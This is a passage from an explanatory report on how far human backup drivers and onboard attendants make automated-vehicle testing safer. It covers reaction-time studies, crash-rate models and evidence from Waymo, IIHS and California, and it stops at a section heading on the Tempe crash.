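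The drivers responded to every failure, but sometimes too late to stay in their lane. The centre of the car crossed into another lane in 50 of the 356 usable cases, including 15 when the driver had no game to play. Drivers also responded faster with practice, taking 2.2 seconds for the first failure in a set and 1.6 seconds for the third. For a backup driver, the first serious failure in months is probably more like the first failure in a set than the third.

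*Modeling driver behavior during automated vehicle platooning failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) compared silent failures with failures that came with an alert. The 64 participants followed another vehicle at 65 mph in a simulator. In some drives the lead vehicle braked, and in others it changed lanes to reveal a stalled car. The silent-failure group was typically slower to respond, but the difference was not statistically significant.

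That result is mildly encouraging for backup drivers, but McDonald and colleagues call it a best case. They told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and concentrate on the drive. They also excluded 11 of the 256 drives because these ended in a crash, which removes some of the worst responses from the comparison.

### Why a watching driver may wait

McDonald and colleagues also modelled how drivers decide to brake. As a car gets closer to something, the thing takes up more of the driver's view, which psychologists call looming. In the model, the driver compares the looming they see with the looming they expected, and brakes when enough of the difference has built up:

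dA/dt = kε(t) − M + noise

Here A is the accumulated evidence, ε is the difference between observed and expected looming, and k and M are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The driver brakes when A reaches 1. If ε stays constant and M and the noise are ignored, the driver brakes after 1/(kε) seconds, so halving ε doubles the delay.

This may partly explain why some drivers in the Volvo experiments watched the obstacle and still hit it. If a driver expects the car to brake, evidence that something is wrong starts to build up only when the car should have begun braking and hasn't. In the 40 mph example, the car would already have travelled some of the 45 metres by then, and a complacent driver would wait even longer.

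A reasonable estimate of an alert driver's response time seems to be 1 to 1.5 seconds for an obvious failure and 2 to 3 seconds for a subtle one. Both estimates come from people who expected to have to intervene, so they are probably too low for a professional driver who hasn't seen a serious error in months.

### What test drivers' records show

Companies' disengagement reports suggest that test drivers are faster. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) found that drivers in the California trials took control an average of 0.83 seconds after a disengagement, though this varied with the type of disengagement and road. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from later data on 1,143 takeovers from four companies. The companies' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

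In the 40 mph example, a driver who took 0.83 seconds to react would stop with about 7 metres to spare, and one who took 1.14 seconds would stop with less than 2 metres. A driver who took the slowest company's average time would not touch the brake before the collision.

Test drivers probably take over faster than members of the public who are using a tablet. But these records are poor evidence of how quickly drivers respond to silent failures, in which the system gives no alert. A company can measure the time from an alert to the driver's hand on the wheel. Ansar and Farooq point out that when drivers take over on their own initiative, there is no request to measure from. Like disengagement counts, the averages also leave out errors the driver never noticed.

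Reaction times can also understate how useful good drivers are, because a driver who anticipates trouble may act before there is anything to react to. In Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues' *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, eight professional driving assessors supervised what appeared to be an automated car in Dutch traffic jams. Their main task was to monitor the system and take over whenever they thought it necessary, and they took over 43 times without any request. They generally stayed attentive, though the researchers had asked them to describe their thoughts aloud, which probably helped them concentrate, and the sessions averaged only a little over an hour.

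### After the first input

The stopping-distance example assumes the car brakes at full strength as soon as the driver responds, but drivers press the pedal more gradually. In McDonald and colleagues' model of urgent braking, deceleration rose from 0.4 to 7.4 m/s² over about 1.6 seconds.

A driver who responded in one second but braked like this would need about 53 metres to stop instead of 41, and would hit the hazard at roughly 24 mph. To stop in time, they would have to respond within 0.6 seconds. McDonald and colleagues' participants were ordinary drivers in a simulator, and a trained backup driver may well brake harder. A company could check this on a test track by recording both when the driver's foot reaches the pedal and how quickly the brake pressure rises.

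Drivers may also leave their lane as they take over. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) had 40 people take over on a bend in a simulator after a sound and a warning icon. They were supposed to stay in their lane, and all but one described their takeover as successful, but 69% of the takeovers included an unintended lane departure. The average maximum drift was about 0.9 metres at 55 mph and 2 metres at 65 mph. The researchers suggest that cars with a human backup may need a lower speed limit than ordinary cars.

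In the same experiment, 78% of participants first responded by steering or accelerating rather than braking. About a third of them later remembered braking. A company investigating a takeover should therefore trust the vehicle's log over the driver's account.

Drivers take longer to regain steady control than to start steering or braking. McDonald and colleagues cite evidence that drivers can need up to 40 seconds to return to normal driving. This delay matters more for a backup driver who swerves on a freeway and has to keep driving than for one who brakes to a stop.

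### Pedals, buttons and handheld controllers

All these times also depend on which controls the person has to use. A backup driver with a foot near the brake can slow the car with one short movement. In Pipkorn and colleagues' experiment, participants had to hold down two buttons on the Volvo's steering wheel for 0.6 seconds to switch the automation off. That delay was acceptable with several seconds' notice. At 40 mph, however, the car would travel another 11 metres in that time, and a driver who would have stopped after a one-second response would instead hit the hazard at 21 mph. A car with a backup driver should let the pedals and steering wheel override the software immediately.

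An onboard attendant with a stop button can't steer, and the button may not brake as hard as a foot on the pedal. If it slows the vehicle at 4 m/s², to avoid throwing standing passengers to the floor, the braking distance at 40 mph is 40 metres. The attendant then has under 0.3 seconds to see the hazard and press the button, which hardly anyone could do.

A handheld controller also lets an attendant steer to some extent, but only once they are holding it. If they need three seconds to pick it up and select manual mode, a vehicle at 40 mph travels 54 metres in that time, which takes it past the hazard. The controller is even less useful if it has been put away, as it was when a truck backed into a shuttle in Las Vegas in 2017.

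Shuttles usually go much more slowly than this. At 15 mph, an attendant who took three seconds to start braking at 4 m/s² would stop the shuttle in about 26 metres, well short of a hazard 45 metres away. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, though, the attendant has about 0.65 seconds to start braking in order to stop in time, so they need to have the button under their hand already.

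## How a safety case counts on the backup driver

A company testing a prototype on public roads argues in its safety case that the software will sometimes fail but the backup driver will catch the failures, so the car and driver together are acceptably safe. The essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars* accepts that such testing puts the public at risk, since nobody expects either the cars or the drivers to be perfect. It asks how much risk is tolerable and compares the prototypes with teenage learners, who also drive on public roads with an adult beside them.

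Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, list what a company must show for this argument to be credible. The driver must be alert, able to respond in time, and able to manage the failure adequately. The software must also fail only in ways, and at a rate, that a person can supervise. For example, hiring better drivers won't help much if a car sometimes swerves into the next lane at 65 mph without warning.

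### Counting the crashes

Koopman and Osyk multiply the software's failure rate by the share of failures that the driver doesn't deal with. A simple model adds the driver's own mistakes. Over a million miles, let

- λ be the number of software failures that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in
- c be the share of these failures that the driver catches
- h be the number of crashes that harmful takeovers cause.

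Then

crashes with a backup driver = λ(1 − c) + h

crashes without one = λ

(In the earlier formula, λ was F, h was H and c was n × d × a.) The driver makes the car safer only while λc is greater than h, so the break-even point is λ = h/c. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| λ | c | h | Crashes with a driver | Crashes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
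| 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

Cutting λ from 1,000 to 10 makes the software 100 times better, but the supervised car still crashes once per million miles, because the driver now misses one failure in ten instead of one in a thousand. In between, when λ is 100, the supervised car is five times as dangerous as it was at the start. The company still benefits because its software is much closer to driving alone, but other people on the road are no safer during the tests.

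When λ is 0.1, the driver prevents 0.05 crashes and causes 0.1, so the car would be safer without the driver. With these values of c and h, the driver prevents as many crashes as they cause when λ is 0.2.

With a backup driver, the car's crash rate can be no higher than λ, its rate per million miles without one, plus the rate of crashes the driver causes. Suppose a company has reached one crash per million miles with a driver. If it then gets λ below 1, the rate with a driver must also fall below 1, unless drivers cause enough crashes by taking over to cancel the gain.

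A backup driver can help a great deal and the car can still be too dangerous to test. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), a paper on software that supervises other software, measures the monitor's benefit and the remaining danger separately. Safety gain compares the system with and without its monitor, and can be negative. Residual hazard compares the monitored system with an ideal one. For a backup driver, the safety gain is λc − h and the residual hazard is λ(1 − c) + h. A driver who catches 990 of the 1,000 failures in a million miles has a large safety gain, but ten crashes still happen.

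The model also counts every crash equally. A driver who brakes late and hits something at 18 mph instead of 40 counts as a failure, even though they may have saved a life. A company could partly fix this by estimating λ, c and h separately for crashes that injure someone.

### Why the driver may catch a smaller share

Koopman and Osyk argue that, counter-intuitively, supervision gets harder as the software matures. A driver who covers 100 miles a shift faces a would-be crash every ten shifts when λ is 1,000, but only about every four years when λ is 10. Research on vigilance and complacency suggests that the driver in the second case will check the car less and be slower to believe that anything is wrong.

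The share can also fall while the driver's attention stays the same. Suppose the software has 90 easy failures per million miles, of which the driver catches 95%, and 10 hard ones, of which the driver catches 40%. Overall, c is about 0.9. If the engineers then fix 80 of the easy failures, the software fails one-fifth as often, but c drops to about 0.68, and crashes with a driver fall only from 10.5 to 6.5 per million miles.

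Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether c stays constant, using a machine in place of the backup driver. In a simulator, a neural network drove a car around a town. A separate program, the monitor, looked for obstacles with a laser sensor and could brake in an emergency. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and ran each version on 2,400 trips. Whenever the car crashed, they replayed the trip with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds, to see whether it would have prevented the crash.

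| Traffic | Version of the network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles on the road, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 when it drove alone, but 18% more often when it had the monitor. With the monitor, version 5 crashed more often than version 2 at all four traffic levels the researchers tried. An engineer who assumed the monitor was as effective with version 5 as with version 2 would have underestimated version 5's crash rate with the monitor by an average of 39% across the four levels.

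The monitor was a program and couldn't get bored, so the share of failures it caught fell because the failures changed. Fixing easy failures can't by itself make the supervised car worse, so the extra training presumably also gave the network new behaviors that the monitor handled badly.

However, version 5 was safer than version 1 in every setting, with or without the monitor, so training helped overall. The simulated car also crashed every few kilometres, far more often than any car a company would put on a road. Terrosi and colleagues claim only to have shown that the effect can happen, and say their numbers don't carry over to real vehicles.

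There is less direct evidence about people. Gerling Konrad and colleagues report that their safety drivers paid less attention as they got used to the car. But the study was small, and the researchers didn't vary the software's reliability. A better experiment would give professional drivers identical failures at different intervals, such as once an hour for some and once a month for others. This would separate the effect of rarer failures from the effect of harder ones.

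So c probably falls as software improves, but nobody can say how quickly, and it doesn't have to fall at every step. Engineers could start with the failures that drivers are worst at catching, even if other failures are more common. In the example with 90 easy and 10 hard failures, fixing just the 10 hard ones would cut crashes with a driver from 10.5 to 4.5, which is better than fixing 80 easy ones.

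Better software might also affect h. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a network could learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard, risking a rear-end collision. Their simulation left out such crashes. A human driver might also brake hard in response, or swerve, as a Waymo backup driver did before hitting a motorcyclist in Mountain View, California, in 2018.

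### When the car and the driver miss the same thing

A safety case can estimate how often the software and the driver will both fail by multiplying the software's failure rate by the rate at which drivers miss hazards in general, but only if the two are independent. That means the driver is no more likely to miss a hazard when the software misses it too. Often they aren't independent. Low sun can dazzle a camera and a person at the same moment, and neither can see a pedestrian standing behind a parked van.

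Suppose the software would crash 10 times per million miles without a backup driver, and 5 of those crashes would be due to glare, which affects 2% of the miles. The driver misses 1% of failures in good light and 40% in glare. If the company averages these miss rates by mileage, it gets about 1.8% and predicts 0.18 crashes per million miles. The actual rate is 5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.4, or 2.05 crashes per million miles, more than eleven times the prediction.

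In other situations a person is a better backup than they would be if human and software failures were independent, because people and software find different things difficult. A laser sensor works in the dark, while a person can understand a police officer's hand signals or see that a ramp is closed when the software doesn't recognise the closure. Since a driver could be excellent at noticing closures but poor at seeing in glare, a company should estimate c separately for each kind of failure and weight each estimate by how often the software fails in that way.

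### How many failures it takes to prove that drivers catch them

Suppose that drivers face n would-be crashes and catch every one. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of this happening is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives

m ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that drivers catch at least 99% of failures, a company therefore needs about 300 would-be crashes without a miss. To show 99.9%, which is what the prototype with a λ of 1,000 relied on, it needs about 3,000. If the drivers miss one, the 300 rises to roughly 470.

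Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were worse than the bound, a record this long without a failure would occur at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains for failure rates. It doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. The paper gives the example of showing that a car is as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same rule, this takes about 275 million miles without a fatality.

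To face 300 would-be crashes, a fleet would have to drive 300,000 miles if λ is 1,000, 30 million miles if λ is 10, and 3 billion miles if λ is 0.1. Before the fleet had driven 3 billion miles, the company would have changed the software many times, and c might have changed with it. So c is easiest to measure in an early prototype, but that measurement is weak evidence of what c will be for the mature software that the company wants to release.

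A test track is faster, since a company can stage 300 failures there in a few weeks. But if it tests 30 drivers ten times each, they will soon expect the failures. Louw and colleagues' participants responded faster by the third one. Counting only each driver's first failure would require 300 drivers, more than most companies employ. If the company tests only a few drivers, their results might not apply to the rest of the staff.

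Other evidence, if credible, can reduce the amount of testing needed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that someone already 90% confident that a car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million fatality-free miles, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Someone only 10% confident at the start would need 476 million. Simulations and design checks could provide some of that initial confidence in the software, but it's harder to see what could justify 90% confidence in an untested driver's attention.

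Companies also have to decide which takeovers to count as preventing a crash. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary. They give an invented log in which a software monitor intervenes twice, each time when the car is about 23 metres from another road user and closing at about 7.5 metres per second, but only one of the interventions is necessary. Telling them apart requires counterfactual simulation, which reconstructs what the car would have done by itself. Waymo has applied this method to its own test driving. The result also depends on what the simulation assumes about other road users.

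Salako and Muhammad also found that records that combine missed hazards with needless interventions can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to be cautious. They studied software, but a log of backup drivers has the same problem. A single count of "driver errors" would hide the difference between a driver who takes over at every doubt, and so might have a high c and a high h, and one who hardly ever takes over and might have a low c and a low h.

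Disengagement counts are even worse. Zhao and colleagues warn that companies may try to improve the count instead of safety, and that a falling count can't show whether the latest software update made the car more dangerous.

### What to show before testing

A company needs an estimate for each part of the model before its first mile on public roads, and should choose pessimistic ones. It can estimate λ from simulations and closed-track driving, c from surprise failures on the track, and h from what drivers do when the car behaves oddly but safely. Suppose it is 95% confident that λ is at most 50, 95% confident that c is at least 0.95, and 95% confident that h is at most 0.5. If all three bounds hold, it should expect at most 50 × (1 − 0.95) + 0.5 = 3 crashes per million miles. Its confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%.

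Whether 3 is acceptable is partly a political decision. Koopman (2023) notes that "safe enough" isn't a single number and depends on the driver used for comparison. A sober, experienced driver in a modern car is a tougher standard than the average driver on the road.

The company should also show that drivers have enough time to act. If a failure leaves them one second and they usually need one and a half, c for that failure is close to zero, and training will hardly raise it. The company can instead run the cars more slowly, avoid the roads where the failure occurs, or fix the software first. The track tests should use the same controls, shift lengths and crew size as the road tests, because a driver's results in the first ten minutes with a colleague in the car don't show how they will do alone in the sixth hour.

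Some of this evidence will be useful in more than one place. Zenzic, which coordinates test sites for automated vehicles in Britain, published a framework that lets companies take a safety case from one site to another. Zenzic's work also informed PAS 1881, a British specification for trial safety. Records of driver training and brake tests should transfer fairly well, but the values of λ and c may not, since a new city could have more cyclists, narrower streets or lower sun.

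Once testing starts, the company should recalculate c after a missed failure and stop testing if the total is now too high. It should also check c again after a major software update. Relaxing supervision because the drivers have had little to do lately would be a mistake, since Koopman and Osyk's argument suggests that drivers are least reliable then.

### What to show before removing the driver

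The main requirement for driverless operation is that λ by itself is acceptably low. The company can no longer count on c at all.

This is different from the break-even point. Suppose that λ is 8, c is 0.5 and h is 5. The driver prevents 4 crashes per million miles and causes 5, so removing the driver would make the car slightly safer. But the car would still crash 8 times per million miles, so the driver's poor record doesn't show that the software is ready. The company should retrain its drivers or take the car off the road. If λ were already far below the rate for human drivers, a company might reasonably remove a driver who would still prevent the occasional crash. It should then say that it is accepting some extra crashes to save the driver's wages.

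A company can estimate λ from supervised driving by adding the crashes that the software caused to those that the driver prevented, according to counterfactual simulation. If there are no crashes of either kind, the rule of three applies again, so it takes 3 million miles to show that λ is below 1 and 30 million to show that it is below 0.1.

These miles have to be representative. If drivers always took the wheel to pass accident scenes, the record doesn't show how the software handles them. The company should stop such takeovers well before it removes the driver, or exclude those situations from driverless service. It also has to test how the service will handle jobs that the driver did but no one logged as safety interventions, such as moving the car after a breakdown, talking to police or noticing that a passenger hasn't closed the door.

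The evidence also applies only to a particular version of the software. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles and then releases an update. To make the same claim about the new version, the company needs about 19 million more miles if it is 99% confident that the update is no worse, and about 170 million if it is only 80% confident. Few companies could drive that far between updates, so in practice they need strong evidence from simulation that an update hasn't made anything worse.

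Removing drivers in stages limits the harm if the estimate of λ is wrong. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work on this approach, in which a company limits its exposure at first and expands as safe driving adds to the evidence. If the true λ were 5, a trial of 100,000 driverless miles would cause half a crash on average, while a fleet that drove 10 million miles before anyone noticed the error would cause 50.

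## What supervised test driving shows about crashes prevented

Measuring how many crashes backup drivers prevent requires estimating how many would have happened without them. Waymo attempted this for its test driving around Phoenix, Arizona. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact, however slight, between the company's automated cars and anything else over 6.1 million miles. It also includes contacts that would probably have happened if the backup driver had not taken over.

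Almost all of these miles date from 2019 and had a backup driver in the seat. About 65,000 were driverless. The cars drove in the suburbs east of Phoenix, by day and night, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. They did not drive in heavy rain or dust storms.

### How Waymo replayed a takeover

The researchers fed the car's position, speed and acceleration just before each disengagement into a simulation, along with the sensor recordings, and let the software drive on for a few seconds. They used the software version the car had been running at the time, because later versions had already learned from the same incidents.

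They then checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. An overlap doesn't prove there would have been a crash, since other people would have reacted to the car. In the paper's example, a Waymo slows for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The backup driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps going, so the car behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo slows down and the car behind hits it because it still follows its recorded path.

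When the researchers found an overlap, they therefore replaced the other person's recorded movements with a model of how people respond to a surprise. The modelled person reacts after a delay, then brakes or swerves within human limits. If the two vehicles still collided, the researchers estimated the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car had hit.

### Real and simulated contacts

The cars had 20 real contacts. Another 27 happened only in simulation, so the backup drivers seem to have avoided them. In two of the real contacts, the driver had taken over beforehand, and the impact was somewhat harder when simulated without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted these two as simulated, so they report 18 real and 29 simulated contacts.

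Waymo has since said that its drivers prevented 62% of the collisions, or 29 of 47. That figure includes two collisions that the drivers made less severe but didn't avoid. They avoided the other 27, or 57% of the 47.

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 14 | 1 |
| The Waymo hit the vehicle in front | 0 | 1 |
| Angled, with one vehicle crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
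| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Another vehicle reversed into the Waymo | 1 | 1 |
| A pedestrian or cyclist ran into the Waymo | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Backup drivers' success varied widely by type of crash. They could do almost nothing about being hit from behind, often while the Waymo was waiting at a light. They avoided or softened the crash in 28 of the other 32 cases (88%). So the overall 62% depends partly on how often other people run into the back of a Waymo, which has little to do with the backup drivers' skill.

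Most of the contacts were minor. The researchers expected no injury in 30 of the 47 and no severe injury in any. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. Five of those eight were simulated, and one of the three real ones happened to a driverless car. That leaves seven with a backup driver, and the drivers avoided or softened the five simulated ones. With so few cases, the true share avoided or softened could be anywhere from about 30% to 96%.

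According to the simulations, fewer than 0.1% of disengagements prevented a contact. Since 27 contacts were avoided, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 225 miles. A driver who covered 100 miles a shift would have had a disengagement every two or three shifts, but would have avoided a contact only about once in nine years and an airbag-level crash about once in fifty years.

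### How far to trust the result

All five researchers worked for Waymo, and so did the people who built the model of human reactions. The model also gives only one response to each situation, while real people vary. The researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated crashes might not have happened in reality, and that some disengagements that look harmless might have prevented a crash with a distracted driver.

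Errors of the second kind could matter a lot because there were so many disengagements. If one in a thousand of the apparently harmless disengagements had prevented a contact, the number of contacts avoided would roughly double.

Schwall and colleagues also don't count harmful takeovers separately. If a driver took over and hit something the software would have avoided, that crash would be among the 18 real contacts. There were probably few of these, since in 14 of the 18 someone hit the Waymo from behind, although a driver who brakes needlessly can cause that kind of crash too.

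The backup drivers were probably better than average. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and taught them about fatigue. It had strict rules about phones and monitored the drivers for drowsiness. A company that puts one poorly trained person in the car for a long shift can't assume this person will prevent 62% of contacts.

The study also provides little evidence about the most serious crashes. Nobody died or was severely injured in 6.1 million miles, but that is too short a distance to estimate how often deaths and severe injuries would happen. The simulation stopped at the first impact, so it left out any later ones. The roads were suburban and included no freeways.

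Still, this is much better evidence about whether professional backup drivers are useful than a laboratory experiment would be. The drivers prevented crashes, including several that could have hurt people. The bigger problem with this evidence is that the software is from 2019.

### Waymo's driverless record since then

The best outside check on Waymo's newer software comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used crash reports that companies had filed under the Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024. Many of the reports described trivial scrapes, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 159 crashes, including some doubtful cases.

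Driverless Waymos, which had driven about 50 million miles, were involved in 64 of these crashes. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same urban areas. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where the human figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas. The Waymo was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes, and the researchers judged that it was not the primary contributor in 54.

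The study is a preprint that excludes freeways and relies on the researchers' judgment and Waymo's own mileage figures. But those judgments would have to be badly wrong to explain a difference this large, and the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

Waymo's more recent figures can be roughly compared with the 2019 figures because both count crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. Judging by the simulations, the 2019 software would have had about 1.3 of these crashes per million miles without backup drivers, compared with about 0.3 with them. Waymo reports that its driverless cars in Phoenix have had 0.30 per million miles, in data through June 2026.

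So the software now seems to do about as well alone as the 2019 software did with a backup driver. The comparison is approximate because the 2019 figure for supervised driving is based on two crashes and Waymo now serves more of the Phoenix area.

The improvement is largest in the kind of crash backup drivers were best at preventing. Five of the eight airbag-level events in 2019 were angled collisions, a rate of about 0.8 per million miles. Across all its cities, Waymo now counts 12 airbag-level intersection crashes in 271 million driverless miles, a rate of 0.04 per million. The two categories may not match exactly, but that wouldn't explain an almost twentyfold difference.

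### What a backup driver could still prevent

A backup driver might have prevented more of the crashes in the IIHS study than the ten to which the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor. Most of the crashes that backup drivers averted in 2019 also began with someone else's error. In one, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign. The simulated Waymo braked hard but was still going 31 mph when they collided. In four others, a car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo was preparing to turn right. The software would have turned into the car's path, but the backup driver took over.

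A driver can sometimes compensate for another person's mistake if the car is moving and there is time to act. Of the 64 crashes involving driverless cars in the IIHS study, 23 were angled or side-on collisions. If backup drivers had prevented these at the 2019 rate of 14 in 15, they would have stopped about 21 crashes in 50 million miles, or roughly 0.4 per million miles.

That is probably too generous. The software has improved most at intersections, so the remaining crashes are likely to happen too fast for anyone to avoid. A driver who has had nothing serious to do for years may also react more slowly than the drivers of 2019 did. And even a reduction of 0.4 would bring no net benefit if harmful takeovers caused as many crashes.

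More recent crashes point to a smaller benefit. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 12, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. A backup driver might have helped in about 20 of the 78, on a generous count that includes all 12 in which someone ran into a moving Waymo. The newsletter estimates that Waymo drove over 100 million miles in this period, so a backup driver might have helped in at most 0.2 serious crashes per million miles.

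Preventing some of these 20 would have required a different skill from emergency braking. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't supposed to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Two minutes and 18 seconds later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A backup driver could have stayed off the freeway, or kept driving instead of stopping there.

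In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Anyone at the controls could have moved the car. Understanding AI found that most of Waymo's possible mistakes similarly involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

To fix a bad stop, a person needs to be able to drive the car but doesn't need quick reactions. An onboard attendant with only a stop button couldn't have helped in either case. A remote driver might have, since there were minutes rather than seconds to connect, and that weakens these crashes as an argument for keeping someone in the driver's seat.

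### Why nobody can simply compare the crash rates

Comparing the crash rates of supervised and driverless cars would be more direct, but the data for this don't exist for the United States as a whole. Companies have to report crashes but not how far they drive or whether a human driver was present for those miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Of its 89 crashes in the IIHS study, 25 happened in supervised operation, but nobody outside the company can calculate a supervised crash rate without the supervised mileage.

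In Teoh and colleagues' data, the automated car was the one that struck something in only 1 of 41 crashes with a driver in the vehicle, compared with 11 of 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos. One would expect this difference if backup drivers stop their cars from running into things.

However, the group of 41 leaves out 12 crashes in which the car had both a driver and a remote operator. Adding these makes the share 4 of 53, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The supervised cars also belonged to several companies. These are shares of crashes rather than rates, so the supervised cars might just have been rear-ended more often.

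Even with full mileage data, comparing crash rates with and without backup drivers could be misleading, because companies remove the driver where the software works well and keep one where the software is new or the roads are unfamiliar. Suppose, in an invented example, that the software alone would crash 3 times per million miles in a city it knows and 10 times in a new one. If backup drivers in the new city prevent 60% of these crashes, the supervised cars there crash 4 times per million miles. Someone who compared only the 4 supervised crashes with the 3 driverless ones would wrongly conclude that backup drivers make cars more dangerous.

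A fair comparison requires the same software on the same streets in the same months. A company could do this by assigning backup drivers at random to part of a driverless fleet, but the experiment would have to run for a long time because crashes are now so rare. A cheaper option would be for Waymo to repeat the 2019 study with data from its recent supervised driving, preferably with outsiders checking the simulations. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require monthly mileage for each location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. That would be a good start, but it wouldn't show which software version each car was running.

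### California's partial comparison

California has better records than the federal government, because companies testing there must report their supervised and driverless test miles separately. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used these records to compare crash rates in San Francisco, excluding freeways. They counted a crash as automated if the backup driver had taken over just before it, so a late takeover couldn't make the software look better.

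Supervised cars crashed about as often per mile as human Uber drivers. Driverless Waymos crashed less often than either group, while driverless cars from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, crashed more often than either.

Comparing the supervised and driverless figures doesn't show whether the backup drivers helped. The supervised figure combines Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Lyft, and mostly covers an earlier period than the driverless figures. Differences between the companies' software could easily outweigh the effect of a backup driver. Chen and Shladover consider the samples too small to say whether the automated cars were safer than human drivers.

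More recent test mileage doesn't solve this. From December 2023 to November 2024, companies drove 3,945,171 test miles in California with a safety driver and 552,895 without one, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) gives the previous year's totals as 5.8 million miles with a safety driver and 3.3 million without one.

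At 1.28 crashes per million miles, 3.9 million supervised miles would produce about five police-reportable crashes in a year. If backup drivers halved the rate, there would be two or three. Random variation from year to year is larger than that difference.

The driverless test miles reported to the DMV are also a small and unusual part of all driverless driving. Once a company has a permit for commercial service, it reports its mileage to the state's utilities commission instead of the DMV. Waymo drove 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco in 2024, about 24 times the driverless test mileage of all companies in the state.

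### What disengagement rates measure

California also publishes data on disengagements. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog used miles per disengagement as a safety score for Nuro, which partners with Uber and Lucid. Nuro's test cars went 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024, and the group said the data weren't "exactly a vote of confidence".

Nuro's software may have got worse, or the company may have told its drivers to step in sooner. Stepping in sooner would make testing safer but raise the disengagement rate. The rate also comes from only 244 disengagements over 157,561 miles, and nobody outside Nuro knows how many of them prevented a crash.

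Waymo's 2019 data suggest that the answer is usually very few. Even a large fall in the number of disengagements could leave the number of averted crashes unchanged, because fewer than one in a thousand averted a contact. (Waymo's study counted every disengagement, so the share would be higher in California's narrower reports.)

One study appears to contradict this. Song and colleagues, cited by Chen and Shladover, concluded that 68% of disengagements came in situations where a collision was otherwise imminent. But they studied the events leading up to crashes, so they saw few of the uneventful disengagements that make up nearly all of Waymo's total.

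Companies also differ in what they report. Chen and Shladover note that California never defined the reporting requirement precisely enough to get uniform reports of all the disengagements that matter for safety. By 2020, the companies themselves were questioning the value of the data (Claims Journal, 2020). Regulators say the reports are meant for transparency, not for ranking companies, according to RV Travel's *Self-driving vehicles log 9 million miles in a year on California roads*.

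Disengagement reports would be more useful if companies also had to report what their simulations predicted would have happened without each takeover. A regulator could then count the averted collisions separately and check a sample of the simulations against the original recordings.

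## Crashes and injuries with an operator on board

Crash investigations can show which step of a takeover went wrong. In Tempe, Arizona, a backup driver didn't notice a pedestrian. In Las Vegas, a shuttle attendant saw a truck coming but had no quick way to move the shuttle. In Mountain View, California, a backup driver reacted quickly to one vehicle and hit another.

### Tempe: the driver who wasn't watching

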